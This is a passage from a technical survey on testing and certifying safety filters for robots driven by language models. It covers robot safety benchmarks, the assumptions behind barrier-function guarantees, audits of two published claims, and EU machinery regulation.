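Each dangerous task needs a harmless counterpart, such as carrying the same cup past a book, because otherwise a robot that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Someone who did not write the filter's rules should write the list of harms. Using the same list to write the rules and to test them makes the filter look perfect, as in the three-way comparison by Brunke and colleagues. The measurements should come from equipment that the filter doesn't use, so that one wrong label can't cause errors in both the filter and the test.

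The tester then sorts the runs into four groups. In this example with invented numbers, a robot carries water across a crowded table 100 times in each configuration:

| Configuration | Completed, no harm | Completed, harm | Not completed, no harm | Not completed, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 40 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Geometric filter | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Geometric filter and semantic checks | 60 | 5 | 33 | 2 |

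As protection is added, the number of harmful runs falls from 55 to 35 to 7, and the robot completes more tasks without harm. A tester who looked only at the success rate, which falls from 85 to 80 to 65 percent, would wrongly conclude that the protection made the robot worse.

For every harmful run that remains, the tester should check the log to see whether the filter intervened. If it did, the fault probably lies in perception, timing or the arm's response. If it didn't, either the filter had no function for that harm or the cameras missed the object.

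Ruling out rare harms takes many runs. After $n$ independent runs without harm, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that a robot causes harm in less than 1 percent of runs therefore takes about 300 runs without harm, or 20 hours at four minutes each, for a single configuration.

None of the benchmarks below makes this three-way comparison. They measure the failures of planners and policies, nearly always without a filter, so we have to infer from the kinds of failure they report what a geometric filter could have prevented.

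### Successful runs that cause harm

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, added safety measurements to two existing sets of simulated tasks, the LIBERO tabletop tasks and the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365. They left the tasks themselves unchanged. Their software checks eight limits:

- 200 newtons for the force between the arm and furniture, between a held object and furniture, and in any other recorded contact (three separate limits);
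- 5 mm of movement for objects that the robot has no reason to move;
- 15 degrees of tilt for an object in transport;
- 2 cm of downward slip in the gripper;
- 87 newton-meters of torque in a joint;
- no contact between parts of the robot.

A limit does not apply when the task requires breaking it. For example, the robot may exceed the tilt limit to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

The benchmark's *success rate* is the ordinary LIBERO one. *Safety* is the share of all runs, including failed ones, that break no applicable limit. A third figure gives the share of all runs that complete the task and also break a limit. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the three figures are 96.6, 77.6 and 21.4 percent. They correspond to these counts out of 800 runs:

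| | No limit broken | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 602 | 171 |
| Task not completed | 19 | 8 |

More than a fifth of the successful runs were unsafe by this standard. A robot can also score well on safety by doing nothing, so Fan and colleagues measured the share of safe failures that involved no contact. It was zero in most of their tests and never above 7.2 percent.

All eight limits concern positions, angles or forces, so none of these failures depends on meaning. A geometric filter could probably have prevented many of them, but not all equally well. In about 10 percent of its runs, π0.5 pushed an object it should have left alone, a kind of accident that the filters tested on SafeLIBERO reduced. Tilting a held object, which occurred in 1.6 percent of runs, also has a usable warning function.

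Excessive force occurred in 12 percent of runs and would be harder to prevent. In half of the LIBERO runs with a force violation, the force never stayed above the limit for more than one control step, or 50 milliseconds. Force readings also gave little warning beforehand, so a filter that monitored force would react too late. A minimum distance wouldn't work either, because the robot has to touch the object. Limiting the speed of approach would probably work better.

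Some tasks may require violations. When the robot had to move an object from a drawer to a counter in RoboCasa-365, every successful run of every policy broke a limit. A filter that strictly enforced those limits might make the task impossible, unless there is a gentler way to do it that no policy found.

The scenes contain no people, hot surfaces or real liquids. A robot that kept a full cup level while carrying it over an open laptop would therefore get a perfect safety score.

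### When avoiding collisions isn't enough

In SafeVLA-Bench, a robot can break a limit and still complete its task. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead ends the run at the first violation and counts it as a failure, so successful runs contain no violations. The benchmark has 75 simulated tasks in five suites, and each suite has five tasks at each of three levels. Four suites test motion, and the fifth tests whether a model recognizes a dangerous instruction.

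The researchers trained eight vision-language-action models (VLAs) on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations from levels 0 and 1 of the motion suites. They kept level 2 and the whole semantic suite out of training. Over 150 runs per cell, π0.5 achieved these success rates:

| Suite | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object by a safe part | 78.7% (usual pose) | 59.3% (shifted) | 35.3% (new orientation) |
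| Work with a simulated person | 84.7% (standard scene) | 88.7% (person or objects shifted) | 83.3% (reworded instruction) |
| Avoid obstacles on a table | 58.0% (stationary) | 62.7% (moving) | 56.7% (new shapes) |
| Avoid a hand holding an object | 55.3% (stationary) | 58.7% (moving) | 51.3% (new objects and hand poses) |

π0.5 had the best result in nine of the twelve cells. Unfamiliar orientations caused the sharpest drop. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, grasped objects safely in 79.3 percent of runs when they were merely shifted and in 1.3 percent when their orientation was new.

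Most failures did not involve a collision. At level 2 of the hand suite, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs, collided in 10.0 percent, and failed in some other way in nearly 39 percent. Cui and colleagues found that failed runs mostly came from detours that took too long or got the arm stuck, and from grasping the wrong object. A geometric filter could have prevented the collisions, but it would not have helped the arm find a better route or the right object. In this test, the filter could have raised the success rate by at most 10 percentage points, and by less if some of the runs that avoided a collision still failed to finish. In the grasping suite, the filter could keep the fingers off a dangerous part only if somebody had marked that part as forbidden.

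A filter has more collisions to prevent when the policy hasn't been trained on demonstrations with obstacles. Without any training on the benchmark, π0.5 collided in 75.7 percent of runs and succeeded in 0.7 percent. After training on demonstrations without obstacles, its collision rate was still 60.3 percent. Builders who use somebody else's model are more likely to have a policy that wasn't trained with obstacles.

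Cui and colleagues ran a barrier filter once on a real arm. The arm had to move a bowl to a plate, with a fragile bottle standing between them. With π0 alone, the arm knocked the bottle over. With the filter, it went around the bottle and finished the task. The filter corrects π0's actions in batches, which keeps the motion smooth, but it uses slack variables on the safety constraint, so it does not guarantee that the arm avoids the bottle. A single demonstration can't show how often the filter works.

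### Dangerous plans made of safe motions

Other harms come from the choice of steps. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) consider the instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." One plan is to put the knife on the table. Another is to put it in a drawer and close the drawer. Both plans follow the instruction, but the first leaves the knife within the child's reach.

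Their benchmark, DESPITE, contains 12,279 such tasks in text form. Each task lists the facts about the scene and the available actions, along with what each action requires and changes. A danger is an additional effect that occurs only under a certain condition. Putting the knife on the table adds 1 to a danger counter $d$ if a child is near the table, and nothing otherwise. In general, after action $i$,

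$$d_i = \begin{cases} d_{i-1} + \delta & \text{if the action's danger condition holds,} \\ d_{i-1} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is the amount that the dangerous action adds. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with $d = 0$. The language model receives the fact that a child is near the table, but it doesn't see the counter or the danger conditions, so it has to work out for itself that the knife is a problem. Ordinary software rather than a language model then executes the plan step by step, so the same plan always gets the same verdict.

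The researchers tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner and failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 percent of the tasks. But it produced dangerous plans for about 28 percent (the abstract gives 28.3 and the results section 28.7). GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest, although nearly one in five of its workable plans was dangerous.

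A geometric filter could not have stopped the robot from leaving the knife on the table, because the path is clear and the knife touches only the table. A temporal formula could have, if somebody had written one that forbids leaving a knife there while a child is near. A filter might prevent the other dangers in DESPITE that involve bumping into neighboring objects, but it would not help with privacy or manners, such as when a delivery robot interrupts a church service. The models also recognized such social dangers less reliably. Social dangers made up 15.7 percent of the tasks in which all seven models in a comparison group tried to avoid the danger, and 42.5 percent of those in which none did.

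### Recognizing a hazard and acting on it

In SafetyALFRED, Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested separately whether models could recognize hazards and whether they would act on them. They asked a model to name any hazard in a kitchen scene, then gave the same model a household task and asked for its next action. If there was a hazard, such as a phone in the sink where the robot was about to wash a knife, the model had to deal with it before continuing.

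These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it had an accurate text description of each scene as well as the image:

| Hazard | Recognized | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Misused appliance | 100.0% | 92.9% |
| Spoilage | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| Property damage | 85.7% | 35.7% |
| Unsanitary conditions | 92.9% | 28.6% |
| Falls and trips | 76.5% | 11.8% |
| Average | 92.5% | 60.1% |

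From images alone, the model averaged 33.1 percent on correction. The researchers tested it on only 100 examples because of the cost, so the results for individual hazards are uncertain. The figure for falls, for instance, seems to represent 2 of 17 examples.

The models that failed to correct hazards were often good at the household task itself. Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action in 80.7 percent of the steps without a hazard but corrected only 19.7 percent of the hazards. Most wrong actions continued the task. When a second copy of the model looked for hazards and reported them, the correction rate rose to 32.5 percent. The rate for misused appliances rose from 0.7 to 71.1 percent, but the rate for fires fell from 71.2 to 43.7 percent. Adding a semantic check can therefore make a planner worse at handling hazards it already corrected fairly well, which is another reason to test the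 complete system.

A geometric filter would probably have corrected none of these hazards, since each one calls for an extra step in the plan.

The semantic suite of LIBERO-Safety tests recognition alone. A model sees a still image and an instruction and decides whether the action is safe, and no robot moves. Cui and colleagues tested two models designed for robots:

| Type of instruction | RoboBrain2.0-7B refused | RynnBrain-CoP refused |
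|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful (level 0) | 80% | 56% |
| Harmful by physical common sense (level 1) | 40% | 72% |
| Harmful only in this particular scene (level 2) | 20% | 36% |

Both models missed most hazards that depended on the scene. If the gap in SafetyALFRED is typical, a robot that had to act on these judgments would do even worse. A geometric filter could block only the instructions that require a forbidden motion, and the benchmark doesn't show how many instructions do.

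Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks also began with questions. For the original version, Sermanet and colleagues used injury reports from about 100 US hospitals. They had a language model add a sentence to a situation that changed the right answer, which makes it harder to succeed by treating one kind of object as always dangerous. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, which consists of written injury scenarios, images paired with physical limits that the robot must respect, and injury videos.

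*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports that in the ASIMOV-2.0 results, models understood text better than video, no model reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body, and small models that can run on a robot scored lower than large cloud models. According to *ARC*, Google DeepMind introduced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

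A geometric filter would be most useful for enforcing the robot's physical limits, such as maximum force or reach, because it can do so whether or not the language model processes the number correctly. It could prevent only a few of the injuries in the text and video parts, mainly those where stopping or moving away from a person is enough.

### Do stronger models do better?

Stronger models complete more tasks, but their safety doesn't improve at the same rate. Fan and colleagues compared five policies on RoboCasa-365 under the same conditions. Success ranged from 43.1 to 81.9 percent, while safety stayed between 48.9 and 52.0 percent. The most successful policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed the task but broke a limit in 37.7 percent of all runs, compared with 20.0 percent for the least successful.

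DESPITE shows a similar pattern for planners. To measure how often a model avoids danger even when its plan wouldn't work, Zhang, Qu and colleagues had the software carry out each action as if its requirements were met. Among 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent, but the share that avoided danger ranged only from 38 to 57 percent. A tenfold increase in model size added 26.8 percentage points to the share of workable plans and 4.5 to the share that avoided danger.

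The share of tasks with a safe, workable plan was close to the product of these two figures:

$$S \approx F \times A,$$

where $F$ is the share of workable plans and $A$ the share that avoid danger. If $A$ stays at 50 percent while $F$ rises from 50 to 100 percent, the share of safe plans doubles from 25 to 50 percent, but so does the share of dangerous plans that a robot could carry out. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp comes close to this. When it reasoned at length before answering, its safe plans rose from about 19 to 56 percent of tasks, and its workable but dangerous plans from about 33 to 43 percent. A motion filter would let many of those plans through.

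GPT-5 at its highest setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview avoided danger in 71 to 81 percent of tasks, well above the open models. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap, since DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached only 56.7 percent with reasoning. Zhang, Qu and colleagues suspect that the companies' training methods matter, but the companies have not published enough detail to tell. The tests date from November 2025, and current models may well be safer, but these results don't suggest that better planning ability alone would make them so.

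Training directly for safety also helps. Fan and colleagues took pairs of successful runs from the same starting position, one safe and one unsafe, and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe one. On the Spatial suite, its average safety score rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent, while its success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent.

### How far to trust the scores

The safety scores depend heavily on the chosen force limit. Fan and colleagues based their 200-newton limit on a standard for contact between robots and people, but their scenes contain no people, so it mostly governs contact with objects and furniture. With a limit of 100 newtons, average safety on RoboCasa-365 falls from 49.1 to 26.3 percent, and with 500 newtons it rises to 76.8 percent. Most moderate adjustments change the ranking of the policies much less. The scores are therefore better for comparing policies than for estimating how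 often a robot would damage a kitchen.

The simulator calculates contact forces once per time step, so a short peak may partly be an artifact of the simulation. When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that exceeded the limit for at least two control steps, 64 percent of the force violations on LIBERO disappeared. The 15 policies with success rates above 90 percent still broke some limit in 10 to 22 percent of runs. In a trial on a real arm, which checked two kinds of limit, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe. This supports the general finding, but the trial is too small to give a reliable rate.

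Scores also vary between sets of runs. On the Spatial suite, π0.5 got a safety score of 75.5 percent in the main test and 85.0 percent before the extra training, each over 200 runs. The starting positions may explain the difference. A tester who tested the filtered and unfiltered robots from different sets of positions could mistake such a difference for an effect of the filter.

DESPITE checks plans with software that doesn't use a language model, but a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the tasks and their dangers. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks, and some of the remaining labels are debatable. In one television-cleaning task, the benchmark treats pouring cleaner onto a rag as dangerous and spraying it directly onto the screen as safe, although common advice is to spray the cloth and not the screen.

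SafetyALFRED tests recognition by having a language model judge whether an answer names the right hazard. The correction test is stricter because the model being tested must immediately choose the one prescribed action and state that its purpose is to remove a hazard. A robot that put down a cup before switching off the stove would fail, so some of the gap between recognition and correction may come from the scoring. But Torres-Fonseca and colleagues made the test easier by giving the model a correct history of actions at every step, so its earlier mistakes could not accumulate.

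The instructions in SafetyALFRED include an example of a robot correcting a hazard, which alerts the model to look for one. A household robot wouldn't normally get such a hint. The tasks in DESPITE list few actions that are irrelevant to the goal. When the researchers added 2 to 64 more to 50 tasks, the share of safe plans fell by 18.6 percentage points on average. Real kitchens offer many irrelevant actions, so the published scores may be too optimistic.

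Another reason to include the harmless twins is to measure false alarms. In SafetyALFRED scenes with no inserted hazard, nearly all the models reported a hazard more than half the time.

A builder can add a small hardware test with stand-ins, such as cold dyed water, a broken laptop, a blunt knife, and a doll on a moving cart in place of the toddler. This exposes the cameras to real glare and clutter, and the dye makes spills easy to count. Before the test, the builder should check how the vision model labels each stand-in. If it labels the doll a toy, the rule about children will never apply, and the test will reveal little about how the robot behaves around a child.

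## Stating what the guarantee covers

Tests estimate how often a robot causes harm in the situations tested. A proof of forward invariance can completely rule out a particular violation, but only while the proof's assumptions hold. A builder who tells customers that a filter "guarantees safety" leaves out which violation is ruled out and under what assumptions.

### Writing the claim as a conditional

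Take the gripper that must stay 0.10 m from an object and can brake at 0.3 m/s². A complete claim for its filter would read:

> The gripper will not come within 10 cm of this stationary object if the gripper starts in the safe set, brakes at 0.3 m/s² or more, measures its distance to within 2 cm and its speed to within 2 cm/s, has stored shapes that contain the whole gripper and the whole object, always has a permitted command, and starts braking within 22 milliseconds of needing to.

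Each tolerance in the claim costs some distance. At a measured speed of 0.40 m/s, the distance error adds 2 cm to the margin. The speed error adds

$$\frac{0.42^2 - 0.40^2}{2 \times 0.3} = 2.7 \text{ cm},$$

because a gripper that is really moving at 0.42 m/s needs more room to stop. If it holds that speed for 22 milliseconds before it brakes, it covers another 0.9 cm. The filter therefore has to brake fully at 42 cm from the object instead of 37 cm. A builder who publishes the claim without these margins has assumed perfect sensors and no delay.

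A guarantee that "the gripper will not come within 10 cm of this object" can hold even if the list of constraints is incomplete. Anyone who concludes from it that "the robot will not do any harm" is assuming that the list is complete.

| Premise | Check while the robot runs | Response if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe start | Calculate every barrier function before enabling the motors and whenever a new rule begins to apply | Don't start; have a person move the arm or the object |
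| Correct dynamics | Compare the measured motion with the predicted motion | Slow down and assume weaker brakes |
| State error within its bound | Compare two independent sensors | Widen the margin or stop |
| Complete geometry | Treat unseen space as occupied; watch for unexpected contact | Stop and map the scene again |
| Feasible command | Read the solver's status at every step | Use a fallback with its own proof |
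| Timely execution | Have a separate timer watch for late commands | Brake without waiting for the filter |
| Complete list of constraints | None; only accidents, near misses and complaints reveal a gap | Add the rule and repeat the tests |

The software can directly check the starting state, the solver and the timing. If the robot starts outside the safe set, a barrier filter will push it back gradually. With $\alpha = 2$, a gripper that starts 3 cm past its limit may still be 1 cm past it after 0.55 seconds.

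The dynamics are harder to check because weak braking may not show until the robot has to stop. Suppose a heavy load reduces the available braking from 0.3 to 0.25 m/s². A gripper moving at 0.40 m/s then needs 32 cm to stop instead of 27 cm and overruns its limit by 5 cm. Weighing the load when the gripper closes on it, or testing the brakes in open space, would reveal the problem earlier.

A bound on the state error has to cover the worst case. Agarwal measured a median error of 2.1 cm for his fitted ellipsoids, so the error would exceed a 2.1 cm bound in about half of the episodes. The bound also has to account for the age of the measurement because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a target that was correct when the cameras recorded it can be out of date before the arm gets there.

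Geometry is the hardest of the physical premises to check because the software can't compare its map with an object that no sensor has detected. The barrier function may therefore stay positive until the robot hits the object. A contact sensor then limits the damage but can't restore the guarantee.

The robot should also log each premise of the guarantee separately, because a collision alone doesn't show which premise failed. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a gripper closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable or the arm late, and the missed grasp alone doesn't show which.

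### Why the planner needs no trust

The filter's quadratic program (QP) minimizes $\|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2$, and the nominal command $u_{\text{nom}}$ appears nowhere else in the program. The proof uses only the constraint, which the filtered command $u$ must satisfy whatever $u_{\text{nom}}$ is. The barrier function would therefore never turn negative even if the language model were replaced with a random number generator or a planner designed to hit the object.

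This independence is exact only if the premises hold. A 3 cm error in the map may never matter with a well-behaved policy, which seldom drives the arm close to the limit, but a policy that keeps pushing toward the limit will expose the error quickly. A planner can also affect the premises, for example by picking up a load too heavy for the assumed braking or by sending the robot into a dark room where its cameras work badly. The designer therefore has to set limits on loads and lighting outside the planner.

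The proof also doesn't cover the planner's goals. It would still hold if the planner chose to leave the boiling kettle beside a crib, because no barrier function includes the crib. Even if somebody added the crib as an obstacle, the robot could set the kettle down just outside its safety margin.

### When one rule is missing

Suppose a scene needs 20 rules, and a language model finds each with probability 0.99, about the recall that Brunke and colleagues measured for GPT-4o. If the misses are independent, the probability that it finds all of them is

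$$0.99^{20} = 82\%.$$

If a language model has a 0.99 probability of finding each of 20 safety rules in a scene, independently of the others, it will miss at least one rule in about 18 of every 100 scenes. The filter will then perfectly enforce the rules the model found, but not the missing ones. With 50 rules, the chance of a complete list falls to 61 percent. For a 99 percent chance of finding all 20 rules, the model would have to find each one with probability 0.9995.

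The result doesn't depend very much on the convenient assumption that misses are independent. If the misses never coincide, the probability of a complete list is 80 percent. If they all occur in the same scenes, it is 99 percent, but the model misses all 20 rules in the remaining 1 percent of scenes. A builder might prefer the misses to coincide, since a scene with no rules is easier to notice than a scene with one rule missing.

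The calculation also assumes that someone knows which 20 rules the scene needs. A hazard missing from the answer key doesn't lower the measured recall, so the chance of covering every real hazard is probably below 82 percent.

### Auditing two published claims

Theorem 1 in *VLSA* concerns AEGIS, the filter that fits one ellipsoid around the gripper and another around an obstacle. It guarantees that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle if the scene assessment is accurate, the filtering of depth points is precise, and the ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. Agarwal's paper on protecting several arm links has no such theorem for the working system, but its statement of scope separates the ideal case from the robot as built.

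| Premise | AEGIS | Agarwal's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe start | In the proof, but not in the theorem's wording | Stated |
| Correct dynamics | Not stated; the hand must move as commanded | Stated; the working system only approximates the links' motion |
| State error | Assumed absent | Assumed absent in theory; cameras supply the estimate in practice |
| Complete geometry | Stated, for the gripper and one obstacle | Stated, for five ellipsoids on the gripper, wrist and forearm |
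| Feasible command | Not stated | Stated; the nominal command runs if the program has no solution |
| Timely execution | Not stated; the proof treats time as continuous | Stated; the working system holds each command between updates |
| Complete list | One object, which a vision-language model names | One object, which a vision-language model names |

The proof for AEGIS is sound for what it covers. It lacks a statement about feasibility, but the omission is harmless because standing still is a permitted command whenever the barrier function $h$ is zero or positive and the obstacle is stationary.

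The enclosure premise is weaker because of the 20 percent cut in the depth points. A mug might have a radius of 4 cm and a handle that reaches 7 cm from its axis. If the cut removes the handle, the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining cylinder reaches $\sqrt{3/2} \times 4 = 4.9$ cm from the axis at mid-height, so 2.1 cm of the handle sticks out. The gripper's ellipsoid has a fixed size, so it may also fail to contain a carton that the gripper is holding.

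*VLSA* also presents a run in which $h$ stayed positive as evidence that the filter enforces its condition. This is good evidence that the solver works. But the software calculates $h$ from the fitted ellipsoids, so $h$ would stay positive even if the gripper struck the uncovered handle. A builder has to compare the ellipsoid with the real object to test the enclosure premise.

With its premises written out, the claim for AEGIS becomes:

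The gripper will not touch the obstacle if the vision-language model names the right one, one ellipsoid contains the whole obstacle and the other contains the whole gripper throughout the run, the two ellipsoids start apart, and the arm carries out each filtered command exactly and without delay.

This claim is much narrower than the "mathematically proven strict safety guarantees" in the paper's introduction. It doesn't cover the forearm, the elbow, anything in the gripper or any other object on the table, so collisions in about 31 percent of the tests with full motion don't contradict it.

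Agarwal's statement is a better model for other papers. He writes that each control step satisfies the barrier conditions only for the latest estimate of the hazard's position, and that the program doesn't account for movement between updates or sudden jumps in the estimate. He therefore calls the reduction in collisions an empirical result. In his six simulated conditions, the share of episodes in which the robot touched the hazard fell from 53.85 to 13.17 percent. This result is useful, but it covers only those conditions, not every motion the policy could propose.

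The statement also discloses that the nominal, unfiltered command runs when the program has no solution. A zero command satisfies every constraint as long as all five barrier functions are zero or positive. So unless the solver itself fails, the program lacks a solution only when at least one function is already negative, for example because the estimated position of the hazard has just jumped toward the arm. The unfiltered command then reaches the motors when the software can no longer confirm that the arm is clear of the hazard. Sending a zero command instead would be a simple improvement, because it would at least not drive the arm farther into a stationary hazard.

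Collisions occurred in 18.43 percent of episodes even when the software had the exact shape and true motion of a hazard that moved 30 cm and stopped, so better perception alone would not turn the empirical result into a guarantee. According to Agarwal, adding bounds on perception error, barrier conditions for sampled time, and a term for the hazard's speed would bring the working system closer to a proof.

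### Can a guarantee cover semantic harm?

Guarantees already cover some semantic harms, in a limited sense. Brunke and colleagues' rule against holding water above a laptop is a strict constraint in their filter, so the proof that covers collisions also covers this rule. RoboGuard's theorem gives the same kind of guarantee for temporal formulas about a robot's actions. On this view, once somebody has translated "dangerous" into a region, an order of steps or a limit on tilt, the mathematics works as before, with the added premise that the labels are right. Where labels are uncertain, conformal bounds can limit the error rate, provided new scenes resemble the calibration data.

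The opposing argument is that most of the danger lies in the translation. Ma and colleagues hold that each layer of a robot can meet its own requirement while the whole system does harm, partly because the perception, planning and control software rarely pass their uncertainty to one another. If a vision model assigns a 60 percent probability to an object being a laptop, the filter usually receives only the word "laptop", or nothing. They add that a learned planner keeps changing its objectives and priorities, which makes violations harder to anticipate than in an older machine with fixed tasks.

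Some goals also lack a variable to constrain. Gao and colleagues note that a robot's successfully completing every motion of washing a cup doesn't establish that the cup is clean. Cleanliness needs its own observable criterion. So do "the child is safe" and "the guest isn't embarrassed", and for these it is hard to imagine a criterion that would satisfy everybody.

Ma and colleagues' objection seems too strong for listed conditions, because forward invariance already covers the whole run and several constraints can be enforced together if the QP always has a solution. But they are right about harms that aren't listed. A guarantee can cover a listed semantic rule, such as "no water above anything labeled electronic", but not semantic harm in general, because no one has defined that as a set of states and we still need evidence that the rules capture the harms and the labels match the objects.

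### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The conditional claim is one step in that argument. The theorem proves that the conclusion follows from the premises, and the builder has to supply evidence for each premise.

If $p_i$ is the probability that premise $i$ fails during a run, then

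$$P(\text{listed violation}) \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_6,$$

where the six premises are those in the earlier table except for the complete list. The inequality holds even if the failures are related. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the geometry fails in 1 run in 1,000, the bound on state error in another 1 in 1,000, and each of the other four premises in 1 in 10,000. A listed violation then occurs in at most 24 of 10,000 runs. The true rate may be much lower, since a premise can fail when nothing is near the robot.

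The theorem makes the evidence easier to collect, because the builder can test the cameras, brakes and timer separately instead of waiting for rare collisions. But showing that the map is wrong in fewer than 1 run in 1,000 still takes about 3,000 runs without an error. No number of runs can show that the list of constraints is complete, because a tester can't record a violation of a rule that nobody has written. The safety case has to support that premise with a hazard analysis, tests by outsiders and reports from robots in use.

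### Standards and law

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, doesn't cover household robots, but it shows what engineers expect of a safety function. They rate these functions by dangerous failures per hour. Performance level d, a common rating on industrial robots, allows fewer than one per million hours. A vision model that misidentifies the hazard in about 1 percent of runs, as Agarwal's did, is far less reliable than that.

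ISO is preparing a separate standard for humanoids, ISO 25785-1, on industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. The need for active balance affects the choice of fallback, because a humanoid that cuts its power may fall on somebody.

A new EU machinery regulation will apply to many of these robots from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must meet essential health and safety requirements, draw up technical documentation and have the machine's conformity assessed, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* corrected the start date from the 14 January given in the first printing. An amendment in July 2026 did not change the date, as a note for the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms.

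According to EU-OSHA, a machine has to meet the requirements in its intended use and "under conditions which can reasonably be foreseen". This limits the assumptions a manufacturer can rely on. A proof may assume that obstacles don't move, but people and pets foreseeably move around a kitchen, so the manufacturer needs some other protection for that case. Machines built for research and temporary use in laboratories are exempt, which probably includes most of the robot arms in published filter experiments.

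The rules are stricter for learned safety functions. *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an overview by the law firm Gowling WLG, describes two new categories that always need assessment by an outside body: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines that contain such systems. The firm takes this to include any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function, though the wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers a network that stops learning before sale. The machine must also stay within defined limits however its behavior evolves, which is close to what a filter with a proof provides. Manufacturers must protect software and data that are critical to compliance. For a filter, this presumably includes the list of constraints, which the planner should not be able to edit.

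The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026, moving machinery out of the part whose high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may use those made for the AI Act to show that they comply.

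The amendment also redefines "safety component" to cover components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers people or property. A safety filter fits the first description, but it is less clear whether it is an *AI system*. A detector that finds people for the filter surely is one, and *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational-risk body Eurogip, lists vision systems that detect humans among its examples. A hand-written QP might not be one, although the amendment's list of AI technologies includes systems based on "search and optimisation".

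A language-model planner has no safety purpose, and being part of a regulated machine doesn't give it one. But it could still be a safety component if its failure endangers people. A manufacturer might argue that the filter stops a planner failure from endangering anyone. The conditional claim would support that argument for collisions with mapped objects, but not for hazards such as a kettle left within a child's reach.

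Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion article, criticizes the delay until 2028 because the machinery regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's duties on matters such as data quality and bias. The gap is real, although the assessment rules for learned safety functions will already apply in 2027. In the article's example, a forklift's automatic brake fails to recognize a person, and nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault because the forklift kept no record. The requirements due by 2028 must reflect the AI Act's article on automatic logs. A builder who already records each premise of the guarantee at every step could determine what was at fault if a robot failed in this way.
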